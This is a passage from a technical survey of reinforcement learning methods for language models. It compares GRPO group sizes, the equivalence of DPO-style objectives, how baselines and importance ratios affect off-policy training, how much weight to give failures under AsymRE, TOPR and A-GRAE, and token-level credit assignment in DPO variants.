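Single-attempt accuracy rises steadily with group size, but how much weight this deserves depends on what the runs held fixed. Plyusov and colleagues measure sampling in completions per prompt, and they do not state in the main text whether the runs matched in training steps or in total completions. If the runs matched in steps, groups of 32 used sixteen times as many completions as pairs to gain 3 points, which agrees well with Wu and colleagues. If they matched in total completions, the gain required no extra sampling and would be a real argument against pairs.

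The results for 256 attempts favour pairs, and the middle sizes do worst. Plyusov and colleagues explain this with the chance that a group is informative but misses a rare way of solving the problem. Let $\mu$ be the success rate and $\tau$ the probability of the rare solution. The chance is

$$(1-\tau)^G - (\mu-\tau)^G - (1-\mu)^G$$

With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.05$, the probability that a group produces an update but misses the rare solution is 45% for pairs, 71% for groups of 4, 66% for groups of 8, 44% for groups of 16 and 19% for groups of 32. Such an update tends to move probability towards the common solutions. Pairs often avoid this because they produce no update at all, and large groups because they sample the rare solution. The peak depends on $\mu$ and $\tau$, so the formula explains the shape of the results better than it predicts the worst group size.

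Part of the loss at medium group sizes comes from the weights. Plyusov and colleagues multiplied all the weights in a group by $(1-\hat p)^\gamma$, which reduces the influence of groups with many successes. With groups of 8, this raised the two scores to 38.6 and 70.3, close to plain GRPO's scores with groups of 32.

*BroRL* (2025) recommends large groups because they make an update less likely to lower the total probability of correct answers. The case for large groups is therefore strongest when sampling takes little compute or when the goal is the highest single-attempt accuracy. The evidence favours small groups when the total number of samples is limited.

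### A classification that separates GRPO from DPO

Gaikwad (2026), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, concludes that GRPO and DPO are provably different, contrary to Wu and colleagues. Gaikwad's procedure, Opal, reduces a preference loss to a standard form. It starts with a score for each completion and defines the margin as the difference between two scores. A loss may add a term for each completion, multiply the margin by a weight, or pass the margin through a function.

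A loss is reducible if its margins come from consistent scores, its weight depends only on the prompt, and its function always rises or always falls. Two losses count as equivalent if they have the same standard form. Of the 33 methods that Gaikwad classifies, 25 reduce to 14 standard forms, and 10 of those 25 methods share DPO's form. GRPO and RLOO are not reducible because the way these methods treat a pair depends on the other completions in the group.

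The proof for GRPO is a counterexample that uses the same four rewards as the student's answers. Gaikwad compares completions $a$ and $b$, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, first in a group of two and then in a group with two other completions. For the larger group, Gaikwad gives a standard deviation of about 0.45 and a difference of about 0.89 between the weights of $a$ and $b$. The correct values are 0.438 and 0.91, but the conclusion still holds. The table adds RLOO and a third group.

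| Rewards in the group | GRPO weights on $a$ / $b$ | Difference | RLOO weights on $a$ / $b$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.6 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 2.00 | +0.40 / −0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 | +1.31 / +0.40 | 0.91 | +0.77 / +0.23 | 0.53 |
| 1.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 | +1.26 / −1.26 | 2.53 | +0.27 / −0.27 | 0.53 |

GRPO's difference changes even between two groups of the same size, so Gaikwad is right that the rest of the group matters. The verdict on RLOO is weaker. Gaikwad lists it as group-dependent alongside GRPO but gives no counterexample for it. RLOO's difference is

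$$w_a - w_b = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_a - r_b)$$

At a fixed group size, the difference between two completions' RLOO weights depends only on their two rewards. In the table, it changes only when the group grows from two to four, and it changes by the same factor for every pair. The other completions affect RLOO's individual weights, which is why $b$ gets −0.40, +0.23 and −0.27, but they shift both weights in a pair by the same amount. Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by $\sigma$, gives a difference of exactly 0.4 in all three groups.

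The counterexample also compares different quantities, since DPO's margin is a difference between implicit rewards, while Gaikwad uses a difference between update weights for GRPO. DPO would fail too if it were judged by its update weights, because two pairs for the same prompt can have weights of 0.043 and 0.010 if their margins differ. If the test were which completion ranks higher, GRPO would pass, because dividing by a positive standard deviation never puts $b$ above $a$. The counterexample shows that the group changes the strength of GRPO's preference but not the order of the completions.

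Some of the classification's other results are doubtful. Gaikwad says that equivalent losses must rank completions in the same order, so IPO should share DPO's class, because both rank completions by the same log-ratios. IPO has a separate class because Opal's label for each standard form also includes the function applied to the margin. IPO should also fail Gaikwad's third condition, because its squared loss falls until the margin reaches its target and then rises.

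Gaikwad writes SPPO's margin as identical to DPO's and concludes that switching between them does not change the optimisation target. This conflicts with the analysis by Yuan and colleagues, in which a simplified SPPO loss pulls each completion towards its own target. If both completions' log-probabilities fall by the same amount, this loss rises but DPO's does not change. The two methods could then still agree on which completion is better, but their losses would differ. The summarisation experiments support this reading, since SPPO raised the preferred summaries' log-probabilities while DPO tended to lower them.

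### Which sense of "the same"

Wu, Truong and their colleagues call two methods the same if each update is built from differences between the gradients of better and worse completions. This definition covers the direction of the update from one pair but not its size, which they treat as a design choice. Gaikwad defines equivalence by the preference order that a loss favours, and states that equivalent methods can have different gradients and can train a model to different parameter values. GRPO shares the pairwise update direction with other methods, while the size of its update depends on the group of completions.

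Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, use another criterion, the distribution over completions that minimizes a loss. They argue that even by this criterion, DPO has a different target from the one in its original derivation.

These criteria don't cover where the completions come from. GRPO stops lowering a bad answer's probability once the policy stops generating it, because the answer no longer appears in any group, but DPO on a fixed dataset that contains the answer keeps lowering its probability on every pass.

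## How strongly to penalise bad completions in advantage methods

When training reuses older completions, GRPO loses some of the protection that fresh samples provide, and large negative weights can ruin the model. Some researchers have found that failures should get slightly less weight than successes, while others have found that they should get several times more.

### Why the downward push has no natural end

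If a policy has one free logit for every completion, one sample of a completion with probability $p$ raises that completion's logit by $1-p$ when the sample's weight is +1 and lowers it by the same amount when the weight is −1.

| Probability | Push at weight +1 | Push at weight −1 | Average downward push if the policy writes the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.0099 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
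| 0.1 | +0.9 | −0.9 | −0.09 |
| 0.001 | +0.999 | −0.999 | −0.001 |

The push to raise a completion's probability weakens as that probability rises, but the push to lower it strengthens as the probability falls. On-policy sampling offsets this, as the last column shows, because the model generates the completion less often as it becomes less likely, whereas training on a stored dataset keeps using it at the same rate.

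Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, describe the problem through the objective. With rewards of +1 and −1 and completions from a sampling policy $\mu$, REINFORCE without any correction maximises

$$\sum_{y\ \text{good}} \mu(y)\log\pi_\theta(y) \;-\; \sum_{y\ \text{bad}} \mu(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

The first sum has a maximum, but the second part grows without limit as the probability of even one bad completion approaches zero.

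A positive weight moves probability to a completion that has been judged, whereas a negative weight moves it to all the other completions, most of which are unchecked. Most of this probability goes to completions that are already likely, as in the squeezing effect under DPO.

### What the baseline does to old samples

On-policy, the baseline has no effect on the expected update, because the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own samples is zero. For samples from another policy $\mu$, that average is

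$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = -\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

This follows from the definition of the KL divergence, in which only the term $-\sum_y\mu(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)$ depends on the parameters. The expected update with baseline $b$ is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

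Raising the baseline pushes the policy away from the policy that generated the samples, and lowering it pulls the policy back. When the two policies are identical, the KL divergence between them is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and the baseline has no effect on the expected update.

In the earlier example with completions A and B, where the average gradient over the dataset was −0.3, lowering the baseline by 0.1 adds −0.03 to the update of A's logit, a small step from the policy's 80/20 split back towards the equal split in the data. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) both interpret this effect of a lower baseline as added supervised fine-tuning on the older policy's completions, including the wrong ones.

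With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and a baseline of $b$, a success gets a weight of $1-b$ and a failure gets $-b$. A baseline of 0 trains the model to imitate successes and ignores failures, while a baseline of 1 ignores successes and only penalises failures. In off-policy training, the choice of baseline therefore sets the balance between the two, even if the developer only meant to reduce noise.

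The choice of baseline again has no effect on the average update if each completion's weight also includes the importance ratio $\pi_\theta(y)/\mu(y)$, which corrects for how often the current policy would have written it. This is because the ratio times the gradient averages to zero. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) derives the baseline that gives the lowest variance. This baseline depends on the ratios and on the size of each completion's gradient.

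### Asymmetric REINFORCE

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, leave out the ratios and ask which baseline works best. Their method, AsymRE, is plain REINFORCE on old samples with an adjustable baseline. For a policy with free logits, each step changes the logit of completion $y$ in proportion to

$$\mu(y)\,(r(y)-b) \;-\; (\bar r_\mu - b)\,\pi_\theta(y)$$

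where $\bar r_\mu$ is the average reward of the sampling policy. The second term acts as a brake that gets stronger as a completion becomes likelier. It disappears when the baseline equals the average reward. Each logit then moves at a constant rate forever, and the completion with the highest $\mu(y)(r(y)-b)$ ends up with all the probability, barring ties. With a baseline above the average, the brake turns into an accelerator, and the outcome can depend on where training started.

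Below the average reward, Arnal and colleagues prove that training converges to

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mu(y)(r(y)-b)-\tau\big)}{\bar r_\mu - b}$$

with $\tau$ set so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the sampling policy answers the student with a lie half the time, an apology 30% of the time and a full explanation 20% of the time, and that the apology and the explanation both count as successes. The average reward is 0.5.

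| Baseline | Lie | Apology | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A very low baseline keeps some of the lies, while a high one eliminates the explanation because the old policy wrote it less often than the apology, even though the two are equally good. Later rounds of sampling cannot bring back an answer once it has disappeared.

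Arnal and colleagues simulated this with 100 actions, with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The sampling policy's average reward was 0.54. When the baseline reached that value, the final policy chose only one action. They then ran 40 rounds, each with 500 steps on samples from the previous round's policy. The policy got stuck on a mediocre action in the first round when the baseline was 0.54 or higher, and baselines just below that, such as 0.525, led to a lower final reward than baselines of 0.5 or less.

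For language models, Arnal and colleagues subtracted the group's mean reward plus an offset from each completion's reward, so that an offset of zero puts every prompt at the critical point. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on the MATH dataset with groups of 8 and rewards of +1 and −1, and refreshed the sampling policy only every 250 steps. Training accuracy improved as the offset approached zero from below, but collapsed at zero and above. In a repeat with Llama, all seven runs with an offset of zero collapsed, and an offset of −0.1 made training more stable. AsymRE with that offset also learned faster than GRPO and reached higher test accuracy, although they call for further testing.

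An offset of −0.1 shifts the balance slightly towards successes. In a group where half the completions are correct, it changes the weights from +1 and −1 to +1.1 and −0.9. A positive offset would shift the balance towards failures, and *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) reports the recommended offset as +0.01.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) independently tested AsymRE, which lowers the baseline, on Qwen3-8B-Base with outdated samples. AsymRE averaged 48.4% accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. The gain came from the easier sets, including 9 points on MATH-500 and 5.4 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. On the competition sets AMC23, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, AsymRE scored 1.1 to 4.5 points lower than GRPO. This would be expected if imitating an old policy helps with problems that policy already solves fairly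 often.

### Ratios, clipping and tapered REINFORCE

Le Roux and colleagues object that a lower baseline buys stability by discarding what the failures could teach. To guarantee stability this way, the baseline generally has to match the lowest negative reward, and then the failures drop out altogether. Their alternative, TOPR, keeps the failures but reduces each one's weight as its probability falls:

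$$w_{\text{success}} = +1, \qquad w_{\text{failure}} = -\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\right)$$

If a failure is now a tenth as likely as it was under the old policy that wrote it, its weight is only −0.1. Fresh sampling would have roughly the same effect, since the current policy would write that failure a tenth as often. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the resulting objective has an upper bound, and that any fixed minimum weight on failures would remove the bound.

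The table compares update weights for a success and a failure at three values of the ratio. PPO's column uses its usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

| Ratio | No correction | Full importance ratio | PPO | TOPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1 / −1 | +0.1 / −0.1 | +0.1 / 0 | +1 / −0.1 |
| 1 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 |
| 3 | +1 / −1 | +3 / −3 | 0 / −3 | +1 / −1 |

The full ratio is unbiased but noisy, because it is a product over all the tokens and can become huge. It also gives almost no weight to a good completion that the policy has made unlikely. TOPR gives such a completion full weight, so the policy can make it likely again.

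PPO's clipping sets no lasting lower limit on a failure's probability, because each batch starts again from a ratio of 1. A token that keeps appearing in failures and loses 20% of its probability with every batch falls to about 1% of its starting value after twenty batches. Clipping also doesn't limit the weight of a failure that has become more likely, which is why the table has −3 for that case.

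PPO and GRPO use a separate ratio for each token, while TOPR uses one ratio for the whole completion, and this difference matters for long texts. If every token of a bad 200-token completion has become 3% less likely, each token's ratio is 0.97. That is well inside the clipping range, so under PPO and GRPO the tokens keep almost their full negative weight. The ratio for the whole completion is $0.97^{200}$, or about 0.002, so TOPR barely lowers its probability any further.

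*ASymPO* (2026) identifies another benefit of comparing with the sampling policy. The comparison puts all the completions in a group on a common scale, so advantages that sum to zero make roughly balanced contributions to the loss. Without it, successes and failures can contribute on different scales, and the imbalance destabilises training.

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on Llama 3 8B with 16 solutions to each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. They made one pass over the stored solutions and used no KL penalty. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed into mostly malformed output. PPO made little progress because most samples soon left the clipping range. DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions did better, but TOPR clearly beat it. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but scored well below TOPR, so the incorrect solutions contributed to TOPR's performance.

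They then used the baseline to vary successes' share of the total weight from 1% to 100%. In datasets with 10% and with 50% correct solutions, accuracy peaked when successes had about 10% to 20% of the weight and dropped markedly above 50%. For a dataset that is half correct, a share of 15% means weights of +0.3 for successes and −1.7 for failures before the ratio applies. Arnal and colleagues' preferred weights of +1.1 and −0.9 instead give successes slightly more weight than failures. The two results are compatible because TOPR reduces a failure's weight as the model becomes less likely to produce it, which AsymRE does not do.

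The correction matters most when there are many failures. With about a third of the data negative and gradient clipping at its default setting, full importance ratios performed as well as TOPR. When Le Roux and colleagues raised the share of failures to 60% and loosened the gradient clipping, training with full ratios made the model worse, and the share of malformed solutions rose from 12% to 31%. Training with TOPR still improved the model.

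In these tests, the model partly learns formatting from its failures. Le Roux and colleagues also trained the 8B model to check solutions to MATH problems, and the share of its verdicts that a program could not read fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. A model easily learns to avoid such mistakes from negative examples, since there is usually nothing good about them. The model's reasoning probably improved too. In a multi-round experiment on GSM8K, they kept only one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. Accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for random selection. The same method helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

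### Training on failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, consider a more extreme balance. As *AGPO* (2026) writes it, their Weighted-REINFORCE gives every correct completion a weight of $+\lambda$ and every wrong one a weight of −1. With $\lambda = 0$, the model learns only from its failures. Arnal and colleagues note that this work is on-policy, which changes the problem. If $p$ is the policy's success rate on a prompt, the expected updates from successes alone and from failures alone are

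$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{success}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] = \nabla_\theta p, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[-\mathbf{1}_{\text{failure}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] = -\nabla_\theta(1-p) = \nabla_\theta p$$

With exactly on-policy samples, the expected update is $(1+\lambda)\nabla_\theta p$ for any penalty weight $\lambda$, so the balance between rewarding good completions and penalising bad ones changes only the step size and the noise.

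The noise does affect which answers survive. Suppose a prompt has a success rate of 0.5, and one rare correct answer has a probability of 0.001. There is a 61% chance that this answer never appears in 500 samples. In that case, with free logits and a step size of 1, training on successes alone lowers its logit by about 0.25, because each of the roughly 250 other successes lowers it slightly. Training on failures alone raises it by about 0.25. If the rare answer does appear, training on successes alone raises its logit by about 1 each time. The average change over many runs is the same under both rules, but training on failures raises the logit by a small, steady amount, while training on successes usually lowers it and occasionally raises it a lot.

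This predicts that emphasising failures will help most when the model gets many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

### Balanced weights and unsampled answers

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, argue that GRPO's balanced weights limit exploration. In a group of distinct completions whose weights sum to $C$, with free logits and step size $\eta$, the logit of completion $y$ changes by

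$$\eta\,\big(w_y - C\,\pi_\theta(y)\big)$$

with $w_y = 0$ for a completion outside the group. GRPO's weights sum to zero, so the logits of unsampled completions stay where they are. If failures outweigh successes, $C$ is negative and every unsampled logit rises.

Yu and colleagues conclude that unsampled completions keep a constant probability under GRPO. This doesn't quite follow, because probabilities depend on all the logits together. Suppose the group contains one good explanation and one lie, and the policy could also have written a vague excuse or a request for a new deadline. One step of size 0.5 has these effects:

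| Answer | Before | Weights +1 / −0.1 | Weights +1 / −1 | Weights +0.1 / −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (sampled, good) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Lie (sampled, bad) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Vague excuse (unsampled) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| New deadline (unsampled) | 0.10 | 0.092 | 0.093 | 0.103 |

Balanced weights slightly lower the probabilities of both unsampled answers here. Weak positive weights raise them, but most of the gain goes to the vague excuse, which was already common. This is exploration only in that it preserves alternatives, whether or not they are good.

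Yu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, using groups of 8 completions, with GRPO's positive weights either multiplied or divided by ten. Multiplying them made the model's output less varied and lowered pass@k for larger $k$ on two of the three benchmarks, while dividing them raised pass@k. They also ran GRPO with a bonus for randomness, tuned to give almost the same entropy on the training set, and this showed that randomness alone did not explain the increase.

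| Training | MATH pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.5 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
| Positive weights divided by ten | 77.2 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| GRPO with randomness bonus | 75.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 |

The gain at 256 attempts is uncertain, because in the paper's main results GRPO has a pass@256 of 95.0 on the same benchmark, higher than the modified version's 94.5.

The experiment also changed something besides exploration. With on-policy samples and large groups, multiplying GRPO's positive weights by $\lambda$ turns its expected update into

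$$\frac{\lambda(1-p)+p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

Under plain GRPO, prompts with success rates of 10% and 90% both count 1.7 times as much as a prompt with a rate of 50%. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the 90% prompt counts 2.8 times as much as the 50% prompt, and the 10% prompt counts 0.6 times as much. Yu and colleagues study the emphasis on easy and hard prompts in a separate experiment, but changing $\lambda$ in this experiment also shifts that emphasis.

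Dividing the positive weights by ten was risky. Of the runs they describe with identical settings, one stayed fairly stable and another collapsed after about step 78. They suggest that a wrong completion with a high probability can gain from the imbalance, because $-C\pi_\theta(y)$ can exceed its penalty. In a group with four successes and four failures, this requires a probability above 0.28. A full mathematical solution almost never has a probability that high, and one that did would probably appear several times in the group and be penalised each time. It is at least as plausible that the run collapsed because nothing limits how far the failures' log-probabilities can fall.

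Their method, A-GRAE, makes the imbalance temporary. It multiplies positive weights by the batch's average reward divided by a constant $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1. With $\alpha = 1$, it scales the successes in a batch that is 40% correct by 0.4, and the weights approach balance as the policy improves. Over the same period, it also shifts emphasis from easy prompts to hard ones. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including their own run of Weighted-REINFORCE.

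| Method | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.4 / 96.3 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 40.6 / 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.5 / 95.0 | 10.3 / 46.7 | 59.2 / 92.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| GRPO, scaled positive weights only | 77.6 / 97.0 | 11.0 / 60.0 | 61.4 / 100.0 |
| GRPO, full A-GRAE | 78.3 / 96.5 | 11.3 / 56.7 | 62.6 / 97.5 |

All three methods that favour failures match or beat GRPO throughout, mostly by a larger margin at 256 attempts than at one. Scaling the positive weights without the second part gives the best pass@256 on every benchmark. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the 10-point gap there between GRPO and Weighted-REINFORCE is only three problems. AIME 2025 is also the only benchmark where these methods clearly expand what the model could solve before training. On the others, they mainly avoid the loss that GRPO causes.

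The benefit also depends on the model. With DeepSeek-R1-7B, which was already much stronger, A-GRAE raised GRPO's pass@1 on MATH from 92.4 to 92.9 and its pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 73.3 to 74.3. With Llama 3.2 3B, every variant in the weighting experiments scored below the untrained model at 256 attempts, though the one that divided the positive weights came closest.

### Correct completions held back by wrong ones

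Balanced weights can still harm correct completions, as they do in DPO. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that correct completions often gain very little probability under GRPO, or lose some, and calls this lazy likelihood displacement. This definition is broader than the one for DPO because it includes gains that are too small.

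The condition for it resembles DPO's. If a group of $G$ completions has one success with weight $w$ and gradient $g_+$, each failure has a weight of $-w/(G-1)$, and a small step changes the success's log-probability by about

$$\eta\,w\left(\lVert g_+\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j}\, g_+\cdot g_j\right)$$

where the sum runs over the failures. Suppose $\lVert g_+\rVert^2$ is 1 and one failure nearly copies the success, with an inner product of 1.5. In a group of two, the success loses 0.5 in units of $\eta w$. In a group of eight whose other six failures have inner products of 0.1, the average is 0.3 and the success gains 0.7. A larger group thus dilutes the effect of a single close failure, but it offers no protection if most of the failures resemble the success.

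*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) examines this in models that call search tools and links it to collapse during training. It finds that the most harmful failures are those with a low probability under the policy, which produce large gradients, and those whose internal representations resemble the correct completion's. But failures that resemble correct completions may also be the most useful for training. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret in which near misses taught a model much more than random errors. A near miss isolates the mistake, but a method that gives every token the same weight also penalises the correct steps around it.

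### When failures help and when they destabilise

Much of the disagreement disappears once the age of the samples and the limit on the negative weights are taken into account.

| Method | Age of samples | Limit on the push against failures | Balance that worked | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsymRE | Up to 250 steps | None | Slightly more weight on successes | Accuracy |
| TOPR | One pass over stored data | Weight shrinks with probability | 80% to 90% of weight on failures | Accuracy |
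| GRPO with positive weights divided by ten | Recent | Clipping | More weight on failures, but one run collapsed | Pass@k |
| A-GRAE | Recent | Clipping | More weight on failures early in training | Accuracy and pass@k |

When samples are fresh, failures are as informative about the success rate as successes, and giving them more weight preserves variety. When samples are old and used without correction, that extra weight keeps lowering the probability of answers the policy already rarely produces. The task also matters, because penalising a wrong answer that shares most of its text with a right one does more harm than penalising malformed output. Extra weight on failures is less useful to a developer who needs one good answer per prompt than to one who samples many answers and can check them.

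Arnal, Le Roux and Yu and their colleagues all trained on automatically verifiable rewards, and none of them tested these balances with a reward model trained on human preferences. It is doubtful that their results transfer to such a model, because subtracting the group mean from its scores can give good answers negative weights. Suppose four good answers score 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Subtracting their mean gives weights of +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. Dividing the positive weights by ten leaves a total of +0.02 against −0.20, so the update mainly makes two good answers less likely and moves some of their probability to unscored text. A checker that accepted all four answers would have given each a weight of zero.

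## Credit to single tokens and steps

Suppose a language model is asked how many books a school needs if it splits 24 pupils into groups of 4 and gives each group 3 books. The model writes "24 ÷ 4 = 6. 6 × 3 = 16. The answer is 16." The first step is correct and the second is wrong. If this answer loses, DPO, RLOO and GRPO give both steps the same negative update weight. SimPO and GRPO's original loss divide the weight by the answer's length, but every token in the answer still gets the same weight.

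This mistake averages out over many answers when training uses fresh samples. But a fixed preference dataset may contain the step only once, in a dispreferred completion, and then nothing offsets the penalty. To penalise only the wrong step, a method needs more information than a single judgement of the whole answer.

### Token rewards inside DPO

A completion's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its implicit reward is too:

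$$\hat r(x,y) = \sum_t \hat r_t, \qquad \hat r_t = \beta \log \frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{ref}}}$$

The policy gives token $t$ a probability of $p_t$ after the preceding text, and the reference model gives it $p_t^{\text{ref}}$.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues treat each token as a separate action and the text so far as a state, $s_t$. They derive what the token terms equal for the best policy under the penalised objective:

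$$\hat r_t = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the token's reward, usually zero for every token but the last. $V^*(s)$ is the value of the text so far, meaning the penalised reward expected from that point on under the best policy. Each token's term is therefore its advantage, which is how much the token raised or lowered the expected total.

Suppose after "Apologise and" the reference model writes "explain" with probability 5/6 and "lie" with probability 1/6, and the finished texts have rewards of 1 and −1. With $\beta = 1$, the value before the last word is $\log(\tfrac{5}{6}e^{1} + \tfrac{1}{6}e^{-1})$, or about 0.84. The term for "explain" is $1 - 0.84 = +0.16$ and the term for "lie" is $-1 - 0.84 = -1.84$. The word "lie" gets most of the blame because the text was likely to turn out well until then.

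Rafailov and colleagues also prove that DPO can represent any token-level reward in this way, up to changes that leave the best policy the same. The proof requires both completions in a pair to start from the same prompt and run to the end.

This doesn't guarantee that training finds the right terms. The loss on a pair depends only on their sum, so a margin of 0.5 could come from one decisive word or from ten commas worth 0.05 each. Only comparisons across many pairs can distinguish these cases. The update also gives every token in a completion the same weight, regardless of the size of its term.

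The evidence that DPO locates wrong tokens is a single example. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR summaries, then introduced two errors into a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job interview. They changed the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the "entry level position" to a "management position", and coloured each token by its implicit reward. The changed tokens stood out, while the others kept similar values. The second error stood out even though it followed the first.

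Rafailov and colleagues call this evidence qualitative and ask for larger studies. They give further examples in an appendix but don't report how often the lowest-scoring token is the wrong one. They also inserted the errors themselves, and an absurd salary is easier to detect than a plausible arithmetic error.

Their test of beam search is less direct. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once and extends the most probable ones. In theory, using it with an optimal DPO policy is equivalent to searching for the highest penalised reward. With five beams, the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries rose by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The improvement with five beams fits the theory, but a more thorough search could improve summaries even if the individual token terms were poor.

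*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) cites earlier work that found disproportionately large terms on punctuation and line breaks, which is evidence against taking the terms at face value.

### Token weights from two contrasting models

Several methods multiply each token's term by a credit $c_t$ before adding the terms up:

$$m_c = \sum_t c^w_t\, \hat r^w_t - \sum_t c^l_t\, \hat r^l_t$$

If the credits are fixed, a token's update weight is $+\beta c_t\,\sigma(-m_c)$ in the preferred completion and $-\beta c_t\,\sigma(-m_c)$ in the dispreferred one. DPO sets every credit to 1.

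Token-level Direct Preference Optimization (TDPO), a 2024 method by Yongcheng Zeng and colleagues, also gives every token a credit of 1. It measures the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model at each position, sums these over each completion, and adjusts the margin by the difference between the two sums. This changes how strongly training controls drift from the reference model at each position. But TDPO optimises one margin per pair, so it doesn't separate a good token from a bad one in the same completion.

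In *TIS-DPO*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue that preference data would be ideal for DPO if every token in a completion had the same expected reward. They correct for real data's departure from this ideal by giving each token a credit, which they estimate from two contrasting models, $\pi^+$, which favours good answers, and $\pi^-$, which favours bad ones. A token's estimated reward is $\log(\pi^+/\pi^-)$, limited to the range from −0.5 to 1.5. Its credit is $e$ raised to that reward in the preferred completion, and to minus that reward in the dispreferred one.

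If $\pi^+$ gives "explain" a probability of 0.35 and $\pi^-$ gives it 0.15, its credit in the preferred completion is 2.33. A word to which both models give the same probability gets a credit of 1. If $\pi^+$ gives "lie" a probability of 0.02 and $\pi^-$ gives it 0.10, the lower limit applies and its credit in the dispreferred completion is 1.65.

Liu and colleagues built the contrasting models in three ways. They gave one model opposite instructions, fine-tuned one model on the preferred completions and another on the dispreferred ones, or ran DPO twice, the second time with the labels swapped. The table shows the share of LLaMA2-7B's answers to harmful requests that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked as safe after LLaMA2-7B was trained on each of two datasets.

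| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 56.7% |
| TDPO | 75.9% | 55.9% |
| TIS-DPO, opposite instructions | 75.9% | 55.9% |
| TIS-DPO, two fine-tuned models | 89.6% | 81.4% |
| TIS-DPO, two DPO models | 96.7% | 92.6% |

The gains in the last two rows are large, and helpfulness scores changed little on PKU-SafeRLHF. The rows for TDPO and opposite instructions have identical values on four of the five measures for both datasets, which may be a copying error.

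It is less certain that the gains come from finding the right tokens. A token to which $\pi^+$ assigns five times the probability that $\pi^-$ does gets the maximum credit of 4.48 in a preferred completion, while a token with the opposite ratio gets the maximum of 1.65 in a dispreferred one. TIS-DPO can therefore also shift weight towards the preferred completion as a whole, much as DPO-Shift does. In training on TL;DR, the weighted reward of preferred completions rose under TIS-DPO, whereas DPO's reward for them fell. This shift in weight alone could have produced that result.

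As a control, Liu and colleagues tested random credits drawn from between −0.5 and 1.5, and the share of safe answers fell to 21%. If they drew the credits uniformly, about a quarter were negative, which reverses the intended direction of training on those tokens. Shuffling the estimated credits within each completion would be a better control, because it would keep each completion's total credit and change only which tokens receive it. The best version of their method requires two extra DPO runs before the main one.

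### Matching tokens between the two completions

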